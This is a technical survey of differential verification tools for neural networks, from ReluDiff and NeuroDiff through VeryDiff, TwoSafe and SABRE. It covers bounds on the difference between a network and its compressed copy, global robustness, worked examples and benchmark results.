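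Tighter bounds save time mainly by reducing the number of splits. In a test of one ACAS Xu property on 42 networks, ReluDiff proved the property for all of them in under 50 seconds, after examining about 66,000 boxes. ReluVal examined more than 66 million boxes, took over six hours and proved it for 34 networks. On average, ReluDiff needed about 14 successive splits of a box to prove the bound, and ReluVal needed about 29. Each additional level of splitting can double the number of boxes, so a difference of about 15 levels can greatly increase the work.

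ReluDiff failed to prove many of the hardest problems. On the largest MNIST network, which has 4,096 hidden neurons, it proved only 22 of the 100 problems in which every pixel varied, and took about 39 hours to run the set. On one group of 45 ACAS Xu problems, it proved 28 and was only 1.7 times as fast as ReluVal.

Paulsen and colleagues acknowledge that ReluDiff suits control systems with few inputs, and that halving one input at a time may not work as well elsewhere. They also tested only fully connected ReLU networks. Each proof covers the score of only one class, so it doesn't guarantee that the two networks choose the same class. A drop of less than 1 in that score can change the classification if another class has a score close behind.

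### NeuroDiff

Later in 2020, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) addressed the main weakness of these rules. Whenever a pair contains an unstable neuron and neither neuron is off, ReluDiff replaces the difference with plain numbers, which discards its dependence on the inputs. NeuroDiff keeps a linear expression instead.

The slope argument shows that the difference after the ReLUs is never more than the larger of 0 and d. Suppose d has a known expression in the inputs that ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The expression

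(d − l)·u/(u − l)

is never below 0 and never below d, so it is a valid upper bound. This is the same upper line that linear bound propagation uses for a single ReLU, but here it applies to the difference, whose range is usually much smaller than the neuron's. By symmetry, a valid lower bound is

(d − u)·(−l)/(u − l).

For the running example, d = −0.1x, l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, so both slopes are ½. The bounds are

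−0.05x − 0.05 ≤ ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2.1x) ≤ −0.05x + 0.05.

Over the whole range of x, these bounds still span [−0.1, 0.1], so the final interval is no tighter than before. But at each x they are only 0.1 apart, while ReluDiff's tighter bounds are 0.2 apart.

The improvement appears when later layers combine several differences. Suppose a second pair of neurons computes ReLU(0.95x + 2) in f and ReLU(x + 2) in f′. Both are always on, and their difference is 0.05x. If the output adds the two pairs, the x terms cancel and NeuroDiff bounds the total difference by [−0.05, 0.05]. ReluDiff uses plain numbers for the first pair and gets [−0.15, 0.15]. The exact range is [−0.05, 0].

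NeuroDiff also represents some unstable differences with new variables. Suppose a difference lies in [−0.1, 0.1] and reaches the output along two paths, once with weight 1 and once with weight −1. The contributions always cancel, but if the verifier substitutes the bounds on each path separately, it gets [−0.2, 0.2]. This is the x − x problem with a hidden neuron's difference in place of x. If NeuroDiff represents the difference with a variable x₃ and treats it like an extra input, it computes x₃ − x₃ = 0.

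New variables enlarge the matrices that NeuroDiff has to multiply. To keep them small, NeuroDiff never defines one new variable in terms of another, so a variable introduced in a later layer replaces the earlier ones that feed into it. Errors from early layers pass through more layers and can grow more, so the tool gives new variables to the earliest unstable neurons first. It also limits the number of new variables with a weighted count of unstable neurons, in which those in the first layer count fully, those in the second as a half, those in the third as a third, and so on.

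The NeuroDiff paper illustrates both improvements on a small network similar to ReluDiff's example, with both inputs in [−2, 2].

| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Linear bounds for each network, then subtract | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Linear bounds on differences | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Linear bounds on differences and one new variable | [−1.65, 1.18] |

### How much NeuroDiff gained

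Paulsen and colleagues compared NeuroDiff with ReluDiff+, a version of ReluDiff that takes its bounds on individual neurons from the verifier Neurify. Neurify's symbolic bounds are tighter than ReluVal's. NeuroDiff uses the same neuron bounds as ReluDiff+, so the comparison isolates the effect of its new treatment of differences.

With the original tolerance of 0.05 on the ACAS Xu networks, ReluDiff+ failed on two problems and NeuroDiff on none. ReluDiff+ proved 44 of the 45 problems in the group where the original paper had reported proving 28. Better value bounds and a different computer may both have contributed to the increase.

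The tools differed more clearly at a tolerance of 0.01, where NeuroDiff proved 138 of 143 problems and ReluDiff+ proved 91. These totals are sums of the rows in the paper's table, although its text gives NeuroDiff's advantage as 53 problems instead of 47. On one property, NeuroDiff finished all 42 networks in 3.8 seconds, while ReluDiff+ needed about two and a half hours and ran out of time on five.

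On the largest MNIST network, Paulsen and colleagues measured the average ε that each version could prove in a single pass, without splitting. A smaller ε is better, and the target was 1.

| Change to every pixel | ReluDiff+ | With linear difference bounds | With new variables | NeuroDiff (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| ±5 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 0.56 |
| ±8 | 3.80 | 2.39 | 3.77 | 1.30 |

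The two improvements work much better together than separately. On their own, new variables help when most neurons are stable, so their benefit nearly disappears at ±8. Together, the two improvements make the bound about 2.9 times as tight at every size of change tested. The abstract's figure of "5X more accurate" is the best case.

NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to 6 brightness levels in every pixel, while ReluDiff+ became less effective at 4. When 24 randomly chosen pixels could take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 problems and ReluDiff+ proved one. With 27 such pixels, NeuroDiff still proved 83, but it took almost 14 hours to run the whole set.

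Both tools require ReLUs and two networks of the same shape. *DiffRNN* (2020) applies the same rewriting to recurrent networks, which process sequences and often use curved activations such as tanh. For an activation σ, it bounds σ(x + δ) − σ(x), where δ is the difference between the two inputs. The slope of a curved activation changes with x, so the bounds must account for both x and δ. LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, also multiply activations together. The paper reports that no existing verifier could compute tight linear bounds for the resulting differences.

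## From compressed networks to global robustness, 2022 to 2026

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff compare two ReLU networks of the same shape on the same input by carrying a bound on the difference between their values through the layers. Later tools extend this method to other activation functions and number formats, and eventually to bounding how far one network's outputs can differ on two neighbouring inputs.

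### Recurrent and quantised networks

DiffRNN, the 2020 extension to recurrent networks, bounds the difference between two tanh outputs in terms of the neuron's own value and the difference d between the two inputs. ReluDiff's slope argument also holds for tanh, but a bound in terms of d alone can be very loose. Raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.0997 when the input starts at 0, but by only 0.0064 when it starts at 2.

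Fully quantised networks need a different change because they round each neuron's output as well as the weights, so that the hardware can store the output as a small integer. ReluDiff's compressed copies have rounded weights but otherwise compute with real numbers. Suppose the original neuron computes 2.1x, and its copy computes 2x and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Rounding moves a number by at most 0.125, so the bound on the difference grows from [−0.1, 0.1] to [−0.225, 0.225]. Each further layer adds another rounding error.

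QEBVerif (2022) propagates the difference through such pairs of networks. The two networks receive different numbers, but there is still only one free input because, as Athavale and colleagues point out, the quantised network's input determines the original's through a fixed rescaling.

### A third zonotope for the difference

VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues presented at the TACAS conference in 2025, replaces NeuroDiff's linear bounds with zonotopes. It propagates one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference f₁ − f₂. The third zonotope starts at 0 because both networks receive the same input. VeryDiff subtracts the copy from the original, so the running example is again 2.1x − 2x.

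The affine rule is ReluDiff's, and it gives d = 0.1x for x in [−1, 1]. Both ReLUs are unstable. If d ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, VeryDiff represents the difference after the ReLUs as

λ(d − l) − μ + μ·ε,

where λ = u/(u − l), μ is half the larger of −l and u, and ε is a new noise term in [−1, 1]. Here l = −0.1 and u = 0.1, so λ is ½ and μ is 0.05. The result is

0.05x + 0.05ε,

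which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The exact range is [0, 0.1]. Subtracting the two networks' own zonotopes gave [−1.05, 1.1], with an error term of about 0.5 for each ReLU. The error term in the third zonotope is only 0.05 because it depends on the size of the difference, not on the size of the neurons' values.

For this pair, NeuroDiff's two lines enclose the same band around 0.05x. Zonotopes have an advantage in later layers, where every neuron that uses this difference shares its noise term, so the term's contributions can cancel. NeuroDiff allows this cancellation only for the limited number of neurons to which it gives new variables.

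The disadvantage is that the two edges of a zonotope's band must be parallel. In ReluDiff's example network, one pair of unstable neurons has a difference d between 0.5 and 1.1 before the ReLUs. The slope argument bounds the difference after the ReLUs by [0, 1.1]. When d is always positive, VeryDiff's band runs from d − u to d, where u is the upper bound of d, so here it gives [−0.6, 1.1].

### How much VeryDiff gained

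Teuber and colleagues compared networks with pruned copies of themselves. Pruning had removed 5 to 30% of the neurons in the ACAS Xu networks and 5% in the MNIST networks. Each tool had two minutes per problem on a single processor thread. The speed-up is the median over problems that both tools solved.

| Problems | VeryDiff proved | Other tool proved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, all outputs (306) | 150 | α,β-CROWN: 121 | 15.4 |
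| MNIST, all outputs (701) | 352 | α,β-CROWN: 175 | 516.9 |
| ACAS Xu, one output (338) | 169 | NeuroDiff: 121 | 43.1 |
| MNIST, one output (1,089) | 457 | NeuroDiff: 410 | 4.5 |

The lower rows are separate because NeuroDiff's program checks only one chosen output. The 516.9 figure probably exaggerates the difference in speed, since α,β-CROWN's settings for MNIST made it spend 80% of its time refining the bounds on individual neurons. The proof counts don't have this problem.

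The third zonotope accounts for only part of these gains. Without it, VeryDiff still proved 149 of the ACAS Xu problems, one fewer than with it, and was usually slightly faster. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input box often enough makes even a loose bound tight. On the MNIST problems, which have up to 784 varying inputs, VeryDiff proved 352 with the third zonotope and 23 without it.

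The method also works after some retraining. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from the MNIST networks and trained them further to recover their accuracy. The third zonotope raised the number of problems proved from 106 to 484, out of 3,200. In tests on networks that classify rice grains, the median speed-up from the third zonotope exceeded 100 when the weight differences added up to less than 20, and fell for larger differences. The speed-up was also smaller with four hidden layers than with two.

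VeryDiff does not account for the rounding errors that occur when a computer evaluates a network. Teuber and colleagues say that no available equivalence verifier has a principled argument for handling these errors. They therefore left out ReluDiff's original test, which compared a network with a copy that differed only in having its weights rounded from 32 to 16 bits.

### Whether a combined network is good enough

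In 2024, P. Habeeb and Pavithra Prabhakar's *Approximate Conformance Verification of Deep Neural Networks* challenged the assumption behind all this work, that general verifiers do badly when they receive two networks merged into one. They build a combined network whose output is the difference between the two networks' outputs, and give it to an existing verifier such as α,β-CROWN. The two networks need not have matching neurons or the same number of layers, and the method benefits immediately from every improvement to general verifiers.

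General verifiers have improved. In 2020, ReluVal and DeepPoly could not prove that a network equals itself. In 2024, α,β-CROWN proved 121 of VeryDiff's 306 ACAS Xu problems on combined networks. It also found more counterexamples than VeryDiff for the MNIST copies, 110 to 62, which Teuber and colleagues attribute to its search for adversarial inputs.

For proofs, the evidence favours VeryDiff, which proved twice as many of the MNIST problems. Teuber and colleagues call their comparison conclusive only for networks with similar weights. They also ran α,β-CROWN on one processor thread, although its developers usually run it on a GPU. They did not test Habeeb and Prabhakar's own tool because it relies on α,β-CROWN. For two networks trained separately, with no natural pairing of neurons, a combined network may well be better.

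### Encrypted networks

Differential verification can also compare networks with identical weights but different activations. Such pairs arise with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting them. Its basic operations are addition and multiplication, so a polynomial has to take the place of each ReLU. For example, (x + 1)²/4 − ⅛ differs from ReLU(x) by at most ⅛ for x in [−1, 1]. Outside that interval the error can be much larger, and at x = 3 it is ⅞.

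A proof must therefore bound the neurons' values, to show that they stay where the polynomial is accurate, and bound how much the error grows through later layers. VeryDiff's three zonotopes provide both bounds. Athavale and colleagues report that VeryDiff supports such comparisons, citing 2025 work by Philipp Kern, Edoardo Manino and Carsten Sinz.

### Why a small difference does not settle the class

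Someone who compresses a classifier usually cares more about which class it chooses than about its exact scores. The relevant property is then Top-1 equivalence, which requires the original and compressed networks to rank the same class first. Teuber and colleagues found that a tight bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs doesn't help prove Top-1 equivalence.

Suppose two networks have margins of 2.1x and 2x for class A over class B, where x is in [−1, 1]. Both networks choose A when x is positive and B when x is negative, so they always agree. Their margins differ by at most 0.1, but this bound alone doesn't prove that they agree. If the first network chooses A, its margin is at least 0, so the bound only shows that the second network's margin is at least −0.1, which doesn't rule out B. A bound of 0.001 wouldn't rule out B either, because the second margin could still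 be as low as −0.001.

The proof in this example uses the networks' own expressions and doesn't need the bound on the difference. If 2.1x is at least 0, then x is at least 0, and so is 2x.

Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits all differential verification, with or without zonotopes. Their argument assumes that the difference between the two networks can reduce the chosen class's margin. If a verifier could prove that the copy's margin is never smaller than the original's, the proof would succeed, but a pruned network is unlikely to have that property.

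The experiments support the argument. On the retrained MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved Top-1 equivalence for 1,401 problems with the third zonotope and 1,433 without it. On the other MNIST set, it proved 885 with it and 895 without it. Computing the third zonotope leaves less time for splitting the input.

In the example, if the first network is confident enough to have a margin of at least 0.6, the second network's margin is at least 0.5, and both choose A. Teuber and colleagues use this idea to define δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the second network to choose the same class as the first wherever the first has confidence of at least δ, a number between ½ and 1.

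A classifier's confidence usually comes from the softmax function, which divides exp(z_k), for the score z_k of the chosen class k, by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j. If this fraction is at least δ, then (1 − δ)exp(z_k) is at least δ times the sum over the other classes, and so at least δ·exp(zⱼ) for each of them. Taking logarithms gives

z_k − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

The margin is therefore at least ln 9 (about 2.2) for δ = 0.9 and at least ln 99 (about 4.6) for δ = 0.99. An upper bound on the difference of margins proves agreement if it is below that value. For δ = ½ the required margin is 0, and the property reduces to ordinary Top-1 equivalence.

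VeryDiff uses this inequality in place of softmax because the inequality is linear. The two are equivalent with two classes, but with more classes the inequality also admits some less confident inputs, so VeryDiff proves slightly more than it needs to. For example, with five classes and δ = 0.9, it includes inputs with confidence as low as 69%.

Teuber and colleagues tested the property on small networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruning attractive. The regions covered up to three standard deviations of every input, rather than a small box around one image. VeryDiff found counterexamples in 1,427 of the 1,600 problems and proved the property in 77 others. α,β-CROWN proved it in 18 and took a median of 324.5 times as long as VeryDiff on the problems that both proved.

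VeryDiff proved 73 without the third zonotope, so here, too, the third zonotope is not the main reason for the higher number of proofs. It matters more for speed and for moderate thresholds. For one network, VeryDiff proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without the third zonotope, it split the input four times as often and had covered only 19% of the region when it timed out after ten minutes. As δ approaches 1, the speed-up disappears because few inputs are left to check. A guarantee at such a threshold is also of little use. In the three cases where α,β-CROWN matched VeryDiff's guarantee, the guarantee required a confidence of 99.99999%.

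### Two inputs and one network

Global robustness compares two runs of the same network on different inputs. This simplifies the affine rule, because both runs now use the same weights. However, the difference between the runs no longer starts at 0.

TwoSafe, the tool that Athavale and colleagues released in June 2026, adapts VeryDiff to this task. The hard part is representing the inputs. Suppose x and y both lie in [0, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. The table shows four ways to represent them with noise terms.

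| Encoding | x | y | x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ | 0.1ε₂ |
| Independent | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ | 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ | 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ |
| Extra term for y | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ | −0.1ε₂ |
| Halo | 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ | 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₃ | 0.05ε₂ − 0.05ε₃ |

The shared encoding is unsound because it uses the same expression for x and y. This leaves out every pair where x and y differ, such as (0, 0.1), even though the third expression has the right range. A verifier using this encoding could approve a network that fails on one of the missing pairs.

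The independent encoding is sound but allows differences anywhere in [−1, 1], ten times the permitted range. Writing the difference as 0.1ε₃ gives the right range but loses the connection to x, so the bounds become too wide as soon as a later step combines the difference with x. For (x − y) − ½x, it gives [−0.6, 0.1], while the exact range is [−0.55, 0.05].

Giving y an extra term makes y range over [−0.1, 1.1]. The verifier may then report a counterexample that uses −0.1, which is not a permitted input. Reducing the shared coefficient to 0.4 keeps y in [0, 1] but restricts x to [0.1, 0.9], which is unsound again.

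Athavale and colleagues' solution, the differential halo zonotope, gives both inputs a shared centre and lets each move independently up to 0.05 away from it. The centre, 0.5 + 0.45ε₁, ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, so x and y stay in [0, 1] and never differ by more than 0.1. They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that the encoding contains exactly the permitted pairs. The pair (0, 0.1), for example, has its centre at 0.05, with each input 0.05 away in opposite directions. The encoding gives the exact range of (x − y) − ½x, which is [−0.55, 0.05].

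We can now return to the small network from the start of the report,

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with two inputs in the unit square that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Let a and b be the differences in the first and second coordinates. The first neuron is always on, so its two outputs differ by a + b. The inputs to the second neuron differ by a − b, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. That neuron is unstable in both runs, so VeryDiff's rule gives ½(a − b) + 0.1ε for the difference after the ReLU. The total is

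1.5a + 0.5b + 0.1ε,

which lies in [−0.3, 0.3]. The exact range is [−0.2, 0.2]. Subtracting the two runs' halo zonotopes gives [−0.7, 0.7], and subtracting their exact output ranges gives [−2, 2].

If these bounds are too wide, TwoSafe splits the problem by dividing the range of a noise term. Splitting ε₁ at 0 gives the parts [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], which overlap by 0.1, so no permitted pair is lost. Dividing [0, 1] at 0.5 for both inputs would lose the pair (0.48, 0.52), because its values lie on opposite sides of the cut.

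### What TwoSafe could prove

No classifier with a boundary between two classes can give all neighbouring inputs the same class, because inputs on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together. In 2024, Athavale and several of the same colleagues proposed a version of the requirement that depends on confidence. If the network classifies x with confidence above a threshold τ, it must give every neighbouring y the same class. As with δ-Top-1 equivalence, this leaves some margin for the bound on the difference.

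In 2026, Athavale and colleagues added a weaker, symmetric version, in which the classes need to agree only if the network classifies both inputs with high confidence. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. With τ at 80%, this violates the original property but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues argue that a user who rejects every answer below 80% confidence would never act on the cat classification.

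The 2024 method ran the general verifier Marabou on two copies of the network and could handle networks with up to 15 ReLUs, while TwoSafe handled up to 500. The table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each property within two hours, and how long the proof took. The lowest threshold tested was 0.6.

| Network | ReLUs | Largest change per input | Original property | Symmetric property |
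|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school data | 7 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.3 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
| Particle jets | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Activity recognition (HAR) | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The older method also proved the law school properties, in about two seconds each. On the three larger networks, it either ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples.

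The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify here. The largest network was among the easiest. TwoSafe proved its properties without splitting, while one ACAS Xu proof took 168,798 splits. The activity network has fewer layers, and its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which they had found helpful in other verification problems.

The permitted changes are also small. The HAR inputs range from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.01 is 0.5% of the range. At that size, TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric property for τ = 0.6.

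For ACAS Xu, the proofs cover only part of the input space, and the property may hold trivially there because the network may never reach the required confidence. TwoSafe tests the centres of its zonotopes to find an input with enough confidence, and it found one for every network except ACAS Xu.

### Splitting on the sign of the difference

RaVeN, which Debangshu Banerjee, Changming Xu and Gagandeep Singh published in 2024, also compares several runs of one network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RaVeN's rule for ReLUs. If d is the difference before the ReLUs, RaVeN bounds the difference after them by the same two lines in d as NeuroDiff. These lines need not be parallel, unlike the edges of a zonotope. For f they are parallel because the range of d, [−0.2, 0.2], is symmetric about 0, and the bound is again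 [−0.3, 0.3].

RaVeN doesn't split, so if its bound is too wide, it can't prove the property. SABRE, a tool Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, adds branch and bound. Earlier tools split on whether a neuron is on or off, but SABRE splits on whether d is positive or negative, that is, on which of the two runs gives the neuron the larger input.

For the second neuron of f, d is a − b. If a − b is positive, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and a − b. Adding the first neuron's a + b gives a total between a + b and 2a, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. If a − b is negative, the total lies between 2a and a + b, and the bound is the same. Splitting once on the sign of d therefore gives the exact range. Splitting instead on whether the neuron is on in the first run improves only the upper bound, giving [−0.3, 0.2], because the neuron is still unstable in the second run.

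After a sign split establishes that d is positive, SABRE can still only bound the difference after the ReLUs between 0 and d, and splitting on the same sign again does not tighten that bound. SABRE may never reach an exact answer, whereas splitting on individual neurons always does eventually.

SABRE chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound. On ACAS Xu, it solved 67 problems that RaVeN could not, but only 44 when it chose neurons at random.

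Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, where the task in each is to determine whether one output can change by more than a given amount. They first ran RaVeN and then applied each splitting method to the problems RaVeN had not resolved. They wrote two versions that split on individual neurons, and the last column gives the better of the two results.

| Networks | Problems | RaVeN | Added by sign splits | Added by neuron splits |
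|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, and RaVeN alone solved 115. CIFAR-10 is the exception, and which kind of split solves more problems there depends on how far apart the two inputs may be. When each pixel could differ by 1/256, sign splits solved 5 more problems and neuron splits solved 16 more. At 3/256, sign splits solved 8 more and neuron splits 4 more. Fukuda and colleagues explain that sign splits gain little when the differences are small, and that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable ReLUs than the others, so each split removes only a small part of the error.

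The networks have between 305 and 9,518 neurons, far more than TwoSafe's, but the results are not comparable because they cover different sets of inputs. In SABRE's image problems, both inputs must lie within a fixed distance, at most 12/256, of one chosen image. Fukuda and colleagues call this global robustness, but it covers only a small neighbourhood of that image, whereas TwoSafe's result for the activity network covers every pair of neighbouring inputs in the input space.
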